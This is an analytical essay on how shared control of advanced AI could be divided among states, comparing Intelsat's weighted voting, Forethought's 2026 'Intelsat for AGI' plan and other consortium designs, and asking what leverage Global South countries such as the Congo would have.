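Countries of the Global South have shaped rules for technologies they did not lead in. In 1967, Latin American states, led by Mexico, banned nuclear weapons from their region in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, although none of them had any. All five recognised nuclear powers later ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members.

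The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, is a closer parallel. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher of Ethiopia negotiated for a large group of developing countries that wanted importers to have a say over genetically modified organisms. Major exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, resisted. The final text requires exporters to get the importing country's consent before the first shipment of living modified organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seeds. The exporters won looser rules for grain used as food or feed.

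At the World Trade Organization in 2001, African states, Brazil and India won a declaration that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health, although companies in rich countries held most drug patents.

These cases show that states can influence the rules for a technology without leading in it, but each group had something the leading countries needed or could not get around. Latin American states controlled their own territory, and importers could turn seeds away at the border. The World Trade Organization works by consensus, so a large bloc could hold up trade talks that rich countries wanted.

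Outsiders would have less to bargain with against a shared advisory AI. A cobalt substitute could harm the Congo without entering the country, and a consortium with its own chips would not need the Congo's permission to run them. The Congo would have to bargain with something else the members wanted, such as cobalt. It would have to do so early, because cobalt would lose much of its bargaining value once the advisor found a substitute.

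## Votes by investment: Intelsat and the 2026 proposal modelled on it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, shared control of a strategic technology among states according to how much each used it and paid for it. It ran the first worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. The United States and its allies negotiated its founding treaty in 1964 without the developing countries, many of which joined later. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a similar voting system for a joint project to build AGI. Intelsat's record is therefore some evidence of what countries outside the founding group could expect from such a project.

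### How Intelsat divided its votes

Each Intelsat member had a quota, which set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The negotiators estimated each country's use of the satellites from its international telephone traffic, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

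The United States received a founding quota of 61 per cent. Forethought gives 60.1, but the treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0, and the 19 quotas add up to 100 only with that figure. Britain had 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05.

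When a new country joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers could never hold more than 17 per cent in total. The founders therefore kept at least 83 per cent, and the American quota could fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83; Forethought puts the floor at 50.5). With that majority, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone.

Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges, large contracts and the terms on which new countries could join, needed more votes. A proposal had to win the equivalent of the largest member's share plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If the members could not agree within 60 days on a satellite design, a budget, a contract or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, and those three countries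 were enough. By voting together, the Europeans could hold up a launch for two months and a change in charges indefinitely.

Developing countries had a weaker position than the Europeans. If they had taken up the whole 17 per cent and voted together, they could have given the United States the extra votes it needed without Europe's help. But they could not have blocked anything, because the United States could have got those votes from the older members.

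A seat on the governing committee required a quota of 1.5 per cent. The treaty put the system's cost at $200 million, so a seat cost $3 million. Ten of the 19 founders had quotas too small to qualify alone, but countries could pool their quotas and share a seat. Denmark, Norway and Sweden together had exactly 1.5 per cent.

Forethought reports that in practice Intelsat's members settled most questions unanimously. The voting weights probably still mattered, since everyone knew who would win a vote.

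### Why developing countries were not in the talks

The US Congress passed a law on satellite communications in August 1962. Within a month, according to Forethought, the US government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use a UN negotiation to stall. They also wanted weighted votes, but expected developing countries to insist on one vote per state. They thought most of the resistance would come from European governments, which wanted to protect their cable and radio links to their colonies, so they preferred to bargain with Europe directly.

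William Gilbert Carter was the State Department's only full-time official for space communications at the time. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985), he recalled thinking that a forum with one vote per country would become a "debating society" and go on for years without an agreement. He and his colleagues looked for the countries whose participation would make the system financially viable. They began with Western Europe and Canada, then added Australia and Japan. Some developing countries wanted the talks held under the UN or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies, but nearly everyone on the American side opposed this.

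The United States still wanted poor countries to use the satellites. After an evening with Gill Carter, a Swiss official noted that Washington wanted to keep underdeveloped countries from feeling left out (*Entretien avec M. Gill Carter, le 2 février*, Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland, 2009). The aims in the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) included both service to less developed countries and a system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership". Grosselin argues that three American administrations put cooperation with newly independent countries ahead of short-term profit because they were competing with the Soviet Union.

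This competition affected the engineering. The telephone company AT&T favoured a fleet of satellites in medium orbit. Each ground station would have needed two or three large antennas to follow them across the sky, and Carter thought no developing country had enough telephone traffic to justify the cost. A satellite in synchronous orbit stays above the same place on Earth, so a ground station needs only one fixed antenna.

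At an ITU conference in Geneva in 1963, the Americans let delegates talk to their UN ambassadors in New York through an experimental synchronous satellite. Carter, who took part in the events, believed this demonstration settled the choice of satellite, though he was speaking more than twenty years later and stressed that this was his own view. The first Intelsat satellite, launched in 1965, was indeed synchronous, and he remembered developing countries starting to sign up around that time.

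Developing countries also had some leverage in Geneva, because the Americans could not run the system without radio frequencies and every country had one vote at the ITU. Carter recalled the delegation asking itself why developing countries should approve frequencies for a system they had no realistic prospect of joining. Developing countries got a system that suited them partly because their votes at the ITU, a separate organisation, were useful to Washington.

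Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen had joined Intelsat by the end of 1965. The list of parties in the UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) also includes Cameroon, Ethiopia, Gabon, Ghana, India and Indonesia. They joined on financial terms that the existing members had set, under an agreement they had not helped to write.

### What changed in 1973

The 1964 agreement was temporary. The position paper predicted that American bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology, and that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for American control of the interim one. The Europeans got those assurances. The UK Foreign Office's text of the agreement commits the members to a permanent arrangement that would be open to every ITU member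 and give all parties a chance to help set general policy.

Negotiations for the permanent arrangement began in 1969. The first head of the American delegation thought one meeting might be enough, but the talks took 27 months, as a White House representative told the COMSAT History Project. The founding treaty of INTELSAT (1971) took effect in February 1973 and reduced American control in three ways.

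Intelsat capped any one member at 40 per cent of the votes on its board, however much that member used the satellites, and shared the excess equally among the other governors. If the United States had 50 per cent of the use and there were 24 other governors, each would receive about an extra 0.4 per cent of the votes. That would more than double the votes of a governor representing five countries with the smallest share, 0.05 per cent each.

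The treaty also changed the board's rules so that a substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. The second route removed the American veto, since the United States now needed three other governors to join it in blocking a decision. The EU Council similarly requires four states to block a proposal.

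The treaty also gave poorer members some seats of their own. Any five countries from one region could jointly appoint a governor, even if they had invested almost nothing, up to two such governors per region and five in all. The board had about twenty other governors. The five could not have blocked a decision by themselves, because the countries with the most votes could have used the two-thirds route.

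The treaty also created an Assembly of Parties with one vote per state. It was officially Intelsat's principal organ, but on general policy it could only "formulate its views or make recommendations". The Assembly decided on amendments to the treaty, formal relations with other states and the confirmation of the director general, while the board decided on satellites, budgets and charges. A second body with one vote per member set general rules on charges and on who could connect, but only on the board's recommendation. Of the six decisions a consortium would face, Intelsat left changes to the rules largely to equal votes and most daily business to votes weighted by use.

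In the 1980s Intelsat had 109 members and served 175 countries and territories, so dozens of places used the satellites without a vote. Intelsat charged everyone the same rate for the same service. Forethought notes that this helped developing countries once Intelsat faced competition, because it had to cut prices everywhere to keep customers in rich countries.

In 1984 President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat on international services, a decision that Intelsat's members never voted on. The Assembly could examine plans for separate satellite systems but could only make recommendations. As rich countries built fibre-optic cables and the Cold War ended, their governments lost interest in Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001. Small states could not use the equal votes they had won in 1973 to keep the largest users in the system.

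### Intersputnik

The Soviet Union had the chance to join Intelsat. The State Department's position paper records that the United States approached Moscow several times in 1963 and never received a positive answer. In June 1964 Soviet delegates told American negotiators that they did not yet have a communications satellite but expected to have one, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*.

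In 1968 the Soviet Union proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, whose founding agreement came into force in 1972. The agreement, as amended in 1996, gives each member one vote on the board. If members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority decides, and a member that rejects the decision can leave. The Soviet Union let members use channels on its satellites free until the end of 1973, after which they were to lease them.

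American officials took Intersputnik seriously as a rival. A declassified memo in the US National Archives warned that a Soviet satellite over the Indian Ocean would cover Southeast Asia and East Africa, and might serve Egypt, India and Cambodia. It added that the political effect "would seem profound". But Intersputnik remained tiny compared with Intelsat, which had reached global coverage in 1969.

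Intersputnik is weak evidence that countries preferred a good network with unequal votes to a poor one with equal votes, because it started years later than Intelsat, had its headquarters in Moscow and came from a country whose long-distance traffic was mostly domestic. Its equal votes may also have meant little while the Soviet Union owned all the satellites, since members could vote on how to allocate the channels but the Soviet Union could decide whether to provide any.

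### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

Forethought's plan would create an organisation to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Nobody has adopted the plan, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the research behind it as work in progress that Forethought does not currently plan to take further. The plan does not limit the AI to giving advice, but its voting rules would work the same way for a shared advisory AI.

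The 2026 proposal has nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join. Any country, and any company worth more than $1 trillion, could become a non-founding member by buying equity and accepting the rules.

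Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

The equity, and with it the votes, would be divided as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population
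- 23 per cent for sale in stages to non-founding members, including companies, which would share in the profits but have no votes

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model, what values to build into it, when to release its weights (its trained parameters), whom to refuse as a member and how to amend the treaty.

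### What the votes add up to

The founders' combined 67 per cent is just over the two thirds needed for a major decision. If they all agreed, they could pass any such decision without another country's vote, including an amendment abolishing the 10 per cent set aside for everyone else. The other countries could have at most 33 per cent, about a third of a percentage point less than they would need to block a decision.

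However, the founders would have to stay almost completely united. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares of about 1.9 per cent and one of them disagreed, the remaining founders would have about 65 per cent and would need outside votes. A large buyer such as China or India could then ask for something in return for its vote.

These figures assume that all the equity carries votes. But companies cannot vote, so every share they buy gives the remaining votes more weight. It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent would count. The table shows the percentage of votes each group would have.

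| Who buys the 23 per cent | Does the reserved 10 per cent vote? | United States | Other founders | Reserved for countries in good standing | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 23.0 |
| Countries | No | 57.8 | 16.7 | 0 | 25.6 |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Companies | No | 77.6 | 22.4 | 0 | 0 |

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. It could then pass major decisions alone, and its Banzhaf index, the measure of voting power introduced earlier, would be 100 per cent. If the reserved shares had no votes, this would happen once companies bought 12 of the 23 points.

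The United States might also start out in this position. The plan is to sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for rounds of training, and nobody would cast votes for unsold shares. The United States would therefore have at least 67.5 per cent of the votes on the first day, enough to meet a two-thirds threshold unless the treaty set it at two thirds of all equity, sold or unsold.

Intelsat's 1964 agreement avoided this problem. For the listed decisions, it required 12.5 per cent more than the largest member's votes, whatever that member's share, so the United States always needed partners. The same formula would easily fix the problem in Forethought's plan.

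### What other countries would get

If all 193 UN member states were in good standing, each would receive 0.026 per cent of the vote (5 per cent divided by 193), plus 5 per cent multiplied by its share of world population. India would have about 0.9 per cent and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about 0.1. The Congo's share would be slightly larger than under voting by GDP and far smaller than under one vote per state. Africa's 54 countries would together have about 2.4 per cent, not much more than the average founder other than the United States.

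The reserved equity would not give any of them a seat on the board, because seats would go only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and the equity is a gift rather than an investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A seat would then cost more than $10 billion, or about 11 per cent of what the Congo produces in a year. A seat on Intelsat's committee cost $3 million in 1964, which is about $30 million today by Forethought's conversion. Small countries could also pool their money to share an Intelsat seat, whereas the new plan has no rule for sharing seats.

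Non-members would have to meet two conditions to be in good standing. They must not train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations without the project's permission, and they must not attack members, including by hacking. In return they would receive:

- some of the profits
- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in AI products
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty or persecute people on their territory
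- a "fair share" of resources that AI makes newly valuable, with no definition of fair

Countries that did not meet the conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The members could raise or lower the training limit, and a two-thirds vote would decide whether a country had broken the rules. The draft treaty has no right of appeal. The ban would therefore bind non-members that might have no vote on it, and this is a stronger reason to give them a vote than the project's effects on them.

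The ban would make little difference to the Congo at first, because it cannot train such a model. Its 0.1 per cent share of the profits could be worth a lot. But the Congo's cobalt output was worth about $4.3 billion in 2024, and if the project's AI found a cheap substitute, the project would have to earn about $4.5 trillion a year for that share to make up for the loss. That is about 3.5 per cent of world output, which is enormous for one organisation but conceivable for the sole supplier of an AI that can do nearly all work. The Congo could still lose the payments if two thirds of the votes went against it.

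### Where the plan and its draft treaty differ

Forethought added a draft treaty in plain English to spell out its proposal, and the two do not match on several points.

The first concerns the votes of countries in good standing. The plan distributes votes according to equity, so their 10 per cent should come with votes. But the draft treaty promises non-members only part of the profits, and lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit of membership. The more natural reading is therefore that the reserved equity has no votes unless its owner joins. India's 0.9 per cent would then bring it income but no votes.

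Under the plan's summary, major decisions need approval from two thirds of the founders as well as two thirds of the votes. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five others, however many shares companies bought. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Forethought gives no reason for the difference, which may be an oversight. Without the founder requirement, the American majority could grow into complete control.

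The plan includes two other checks on the United States that are missing from the draft. The leaders of all the founding countries could shut down the project's data centres with kill switches. The model's weights would also be encrypted and split among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock the model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted copy of the plan, concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

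Even if the treaty included all these checks, only founders could use them. India or China could buy 10 per cent of the equity and still have no kill switch, no part of the weights and no place in the founders' vote.

### Is the plan the best that outsiders could expect?

Forethought calls the plan's founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but says that the plan may still be the only feasible way to get some meaningful international control over AGI. It argues that without such a project the United States would probably dominate AI anyway, through its companies or a government programme, so a treaty that gives eight other countries some power would be better for the world than no treaty.

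This argument assumes that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence, and the footnoted copy states both assumptions openly. The first is hard to dispute while the country has most of the world's AI compute. Intelsat gives some reason to doubt the second. In 1964 the United States could easily have afforded to build the satellites alone, yet it agreed to share some control, and in 1973 it accepted a limit of 40 per cent.

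The United States made Intelsat international largely because it wanted to win over other countries, including developing ones, during the Cold War. Forethought finds no substantial pressure from abroad behind the decision. A similar motive could return if Washington saw China gaining friends by sharing AI. But the United States opposed global AI governance in 2026, so it may not accept even the 52 per cent plan. The plan's author has also become less sure that any international AGI project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what people want.

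Intelsat's small founding group made it quick to set up. Countries signed the first agreement two years after the American law, while negotiating its replacement, with many more countries involved, took 27 months. Forethought has a reasonable case for starting small if AGI is close. But outsiders would have to wait for the second round of negotiations, when they may have much less to bargain with.

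Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Intelsat's promise of new talks was valuable. The 1964 agreement also specified who could join the permanent organisation and guaranteed every party a chance to shape its policy. Forethought's draft treaty promises a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, but it contains no such guarantees. The project might use those five years to build AI far beyond anything other countries have. Forethought observes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is likely to grow.

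Changing the rules in the meantime would also be easier than it was at Intelsat. Two thirds of the signatories, each counted once, had to approve amendments to the 1964 operating agreement, and no amendment could make a member pay more without its consent. Under the draft AGI treaty, holders of two thirds of the equity could approve a change.

Access alone might not be enough for outsiders to a shared advisory AI, although most countries could gain from Intelsat without controlling it. A better telephone connection to Lagos or Jakarta did not take away another country's livelihood. The main losers were the owners of older cables and the governments through whose capitals the calls had passed, and those governments took part in the negotiations. An AI advisor that found a cobalt substitute would do its greatest damage to a country with 0.1 per cent of the equity. The draft treaty does not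 list the release of a single answer among the major decisions, so the United States could probably approve the release by itself.

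## Other designs for a joint AI project and the place they give outsiders

Researchers have worked out at least four other designs for bringing the most advanced AI under some form of shared control. No government has adopted any of them.

The oldest of these designs is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a consortium of states that would develop advanced AI in one highly secure laboratory and ban such work everywhere else in the world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and Western technology companies would train the largest models together and eventually build AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving the work to one or more companies and letting people and governments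 all over the world buy shares in them.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt development instead of sharing it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The treaty would probably prohibit a shared advisory AI. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so an AI that only answered questions could still be banned. The draft is useful for comparison because it sets out in detail how two states could make rules for all the others.

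| Design | In at the start | Who can join | Who decides | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Perhaps the United States, China and some supporters | Any state | Not specified | No AI chips unless they sign |
| Allied partnership | The United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands | Probably other allies, but not China | The US government, after consulting allies | Perhaps some access through a separate agency |
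| Open investment | A company and its shareholders | Anyone who can afford shares | Shareholders and managers, within the host country's laws | Products the company chooses to sell them |
| Halt agreement | The United States and China | Any state can sign, but the council controls its own seats | The council, unanimously | No AI chips unless they sign |

### Who would decide

The halt agreement's council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the head of the technical staff, approve inspections of suspicious sites and amend the treaty. All these decisions would need the consent of both the United States and China. On the Banzhaf index of voting power, each would have half the power and the other 191 UN members would have none. Other signatories could attend a review conference every three years. They could also suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. The council could invite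 selected countries to its debates, but they would have no vote.

Only council members would pay into the regular budget, on a scale agreed among themselves. A poor signatory outside the council would owe nothing, but it would also have no dues to withhold in protest.

The treaty would nevertheless ban every signatory from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations without a special exemption. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach the lower limit in about a week. A university in Lagos could therefore need permission from two foreign governments for an experiment that its own government supports. The United States and China would have to admit each other's inspectors too, but either could veto a special inspection of a suspicious site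 on its territory.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small council reflects where power lies and can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They expect that states with real leverage over AI might also get seats. They say the council emulates the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But that board has 35 seats, and the agency's whole membership elects 22 of them.

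Belfield considers three voting rules for the allied partnership: unanimity, one vote per state, and a mixture like the IMF's, with some votes equal and others based on contributions. He thinks all three risk deadlock or the allies outvoting the United States. He considers it more likely that the US government would make the decisions after consulting the others. The allies could still object or leave, and the threat of leaving would be serious while the project depended on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. Belfield also sketches a rival project that the allies could build without the United States, though he considers it a distant second-best.

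The threat might no longer work once the AI existed. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation should continue after the war. Bostrom recounts that the United States ended the cooperation with a law in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. An ally with only a right to be consulted on a shared advisory AI would be in a similarly weak position.

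Hausenloy and colleagues say that members of MAGIC could influence the direction of AI, but they describe no board, voting rule or other way of making decisions. They suggest that many countries could join the moratorium while only a few took part in the most advanced research. A poor country could therefore give up its right to develop advanced AI without getting a vote or a place in the laboratory.

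### What a poor country's money would buy

Under open investment, a country could gain votes by buying shares, without an invitation to join. In Bostrom's example, a company issues three classes of shares. All earn profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy class A. The company might sell class B and C only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and might reserve class C for its founders and other key parties.

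Suppose the leading AI company is worth $1 trillion and the Democratic Republic of the Congo sets up a sovereign fund with $1 billion, slightly more than 1 per cent of its yearly output. The fund could buy 0.1 per cent of the company, which would bring the country about the same share of profits as Forethought's plan would give it for free.

The fund's voting power would depend on the mix of share classes, which Bostrom leaves open. If 90 of every 100 shares were class A, nine were class B and one was class C, they would carry 1,180 votes (90 + 90 + 1,000). The owners of class C would have 85 per cent of the votes with 1 per cent of the equity. The Congolese fund, holding only class A, would have 0.0085 per cent of the votes. It would also rarely vote on anything as specific as a cobalt recipe, because shareholders mostly elect directors and leave such matters to managers.

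A late buyer would get less for the same money. A reader commenting on the paper recalled that Anthropic's first funding round valued it at $1 billion, and that by mid-2025 the company was planning a round at $170 billion. At the later valuation, the Congo's $1 billion would have bought about 0.6 per cent.

Shares could also work as insurance, since they might rise in value if the company's AI made discoveries such as a cobalt substitute. But the Congo could not afford much. At a return of 5 per cent a year, replacing $4.3 billion in annual cobalt sales would take $86 billion of shares, almost as much as the country produces in a year. If AI made the company extremely profitable, a much smaller holding would be enough, but the Congo would have to buy it before the price rose.

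Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, though governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. He asks what the realistic alternative is, since a project run by the US government alone would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is about 0.96 for an American project in which all Americans have an equal stake, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares.

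This supports open investment as a way of spreading profits, but it could spread votes less evenly than the American project would. If a handful of founders owned all the class C shares in the 90–9–1 example, the coefficient for votes would be nearly 0.99. Votes would be less evenly spread than under the American project once the founders held more than about 50 to 60 per cent of them. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, so a company that followed his advice would avoid the problem.

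The American government could also limit what foreign shareholders can do. It already caps foreign ownership of some defence contractors and restricts foreign investors' votes, and Bostrom expects it to want full access to the best AI for national security. He argues that shares would still protect foreigners better than a treaty, because Congress can override a treaty with a later law, while the US Constitution requires compensation for seized property. But if Washington seized a foreign government's shares, that government would lose its votes even if it received a fair price.

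To protect investors, Bostrom also proposes that several countries each hold a cryptographic key, and that the company's data centres run only while enough of them keep sending signed messages. For example, two thirds of the key holders acting together could halt the machines. He does not say which countries would hold the keys. A consortium could give some keys to countries without shares, which would give them power that did not depend on their wealth.

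### What countries outside would receive

The halt agreement would normally let signatories buy AI chips if they kept large clusters in monitored facilities, while non-signatories could normally buy none. Non-signatories might still rent computing time in signatory countries, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too.

Countries that refused to sign could still face enforcement. If there were credible evidence that one was trying to build superintelligence, signatories could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A signatory that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Outsiders would have a much stronger reason to want a say in who counts as a violator than under Forethought's plan, which punishes non-members by cutting off trade in AI.

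The halt would not protect the Congo's cobalt income either. The draft treaty encourages specialised AI for purposes such as materials science, and one of those systems could find a substitute for cobalt. The treaty has no provision for compensating a country that loses its export market this way.

In the allied partnership, users in participating states would get access to the model online or through licensed companies. Participants could also buy the project's older chips. For other countries, Belfield proposes a separate International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would combine safety inspections with help building skills and computing capacity. He points out that 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to the IAEA. Countries that failed the agency's safety standards could not import the most advanced chips.

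Belfield's main discussion of the Global South is a footnote. He gives a moral argument, that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should therefore share the benefits, but adds that many treaties look more like bargains. He suggests that poorer countries might have two things to offer:

- Data for training models. He compares this to genetic material from plants and animals, which countries can trade for a share of the benefits under an agreement called the Nagoya Protocol.
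- Help in preventing misuse. An accident or attack involving AI in a poor country could harm rich ones, as a failure of biosafety could.

He says that both possibilities need more research. Neither seems to give poor countries much leverage at present. A government can refuse to let a plant sample leave the country, but AI companies have already collected much of the public internet. A government could still withhold health records, or recordings of languages that are rare online. Belfield's own chip controls would weaken the second argument, because a country without advanced chips poses less of a threat and so has less to trade.

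MAGIC would start with specialised AI for scientific work, such as searching for a cure for cancer. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that all members could receive the results because copying information costs almost nothing. Sharing the profits from more general AI would be harder, and they call for an "equitable" distribution but do not define the term.

### Objections and replies

The halt agreement requires governments to track chips and monitor researchers, which could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good answer to the worry about surveillance, but it doesn't address the separate complaint that two governments would hold authority over nearly 200.

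The draft has a better argument for asking countries to sign anyway. If superintelligence could kill everyone, a country without a vote would still benefit from stopping it, and the draft treats even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable. Whether this persuades a government depends on whether it believes the risk is that high. The draft concedes that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree. It therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration and hotlines, and bringing in other countries later.

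The allied partnership might reduce the number of leading AI projects from about four to one, which critics could say concentrates power. Belfield replies that rising costs are already concentrating power and that the alternatives are a project run by one company or one country. He ranks the allied version first of the three for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other criteria, second for security and last for feasibility. The legitimacy ranking relies on several democratic governments taking part, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that only one of them would make the decisions.

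A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that open investment would make a fortune for founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made the world more dangerous. One reply was that governments should not confiscate what people had earned under the existing rules, but could tax extreme gains more heavily, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Most of that tax would go to the host country, which Bostrom acknowledges gives other countries a reason to prefer an organisation like Intelsat.

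He also argues that any international laboratory would find espionage hard to prevent because its staff would come from all over the world, and that competing projects would continue unless every capable country agreed to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated both problems. They would vet the scientists and admit only some to the most advanced research, and their moratorium would end the competition. But they set aside the question of whether governments would accept a moratorium.

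So far governments have not, and AI companies have gone far beyond MAGIC's limit. The proposal would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations outside the consortium. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. Their draft uses the same limit, and one of its possible conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI, which is close to what MAGIC was supposed to be.

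### A benefit or a right to decide

The halt agreement, the allied partnership and MAGIC mainly treat inclusion as a benefit. They offer outsiders chips, access, scientific results or safety, but leave decisions to a few governments or do not settle who makes them. MAGIC comes closest to treating inclusion as a right, since Hausenloy and colleagues think states now on the sidelines should influence the technology, but they do not propose giving those states votes. Open investment gives votes only to outsiders who can pay for them.

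Bostrom mentions that a UN-controlled body might own some of the shares. It could hold them for countries that cannot afford their own. Its voting power would depend far more on the class of shares it held than on the amount of money invested. In the 90–9–1 example, $1 billion of class A shares would carry 0.0085 per cent of the votes, while $1 billion of class C, at the same price per share, would carry 8.5 per cent. A company could therefore give poor countries a noticeable share of the votes for a thousandth of its equity, if its founders were willing to give up a tenth of their class C shares.

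## Why founding shares are hard to change: IMF quotas and the Security Council

A country that joins a consortium late, or with few votes, depends on a later chance to renegotiate. Intelsat's members had that chance in 1973 because their first agreement was temporary. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations Security Council have permanent charters from the 1940s. The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war. Governments have complained for decades about how power is divided in both, but the division has changed very little.

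### How the IMF counts votes

Every IMF member pays the fund a sum called its quota, which also affects how much the member can borrow. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on five major currencies and worth about $1.34 in December 2023. A member has one vote for each 100,000 SDR of its quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member.

Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDR and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The basic votes raise Ethiopia's share from 0.06 per cent of quotas to 0.09 per cent of votes. Tuvalu gets 25 votes from its quota and would have almost no voting power without its basic votes.

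Basic votes made up about 11 per cent of the total when the IMF began. Each member kept 250 of them while quotas grew, so by the 2000s the share of basic votes had fallen to about 2 per cent. A 2008 reform package roughly tripled them and, according to the IMF at the time, fixed their share at 5.5 per cent. A consortium that promised its members some equal votes would have to fix the share in the same way, or it would shrink as the total grew.

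The table compares IMF votes with shares of world output and population, in per cent.

| Country | IMF votes | World output | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | 26 | 4.2 |
| Japan | 6.1 | 3–4 | 1.5 |
| China | 6.1 | 17 | 17 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 4 | 1.0 |
| India | 2.6 | 3–4 | 18 |
| Nigeria | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| DR Congo | 0.24 | 0.07 | 1.4 |

China is the most underrepresented country at the IMF, with about a third of the votes its output would give it, while the Congo has over three times as many as its output would give it. Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* notes that emerging and developing economies, including China, have 60 per cent of world output and 40 per cent of the votes. That gap depends on measuring output by purchasing power. At market exchange rates, these countries produce roughly 40 per cent of world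 output, and most of the mismatch is between China and everyone else.

### The 85 per cent rule

The IMF's executive board usually decides by consensus, and many routine decisions need only a simple majority. But changing quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes. Amending the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, takes the same share plus the support of three fifths of the members, according to the IMF. The United States, with 16.5 per cent of the votes, is the only country that can block these decisions by itself.

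The IMF's original Articles required 80 per cent of the votes for an amendment. By the 1970s the American share had fallen to about a fifth, and the members preserved the American veto by raising the threshold to 85 per cent in a revision that took effect in 1978.

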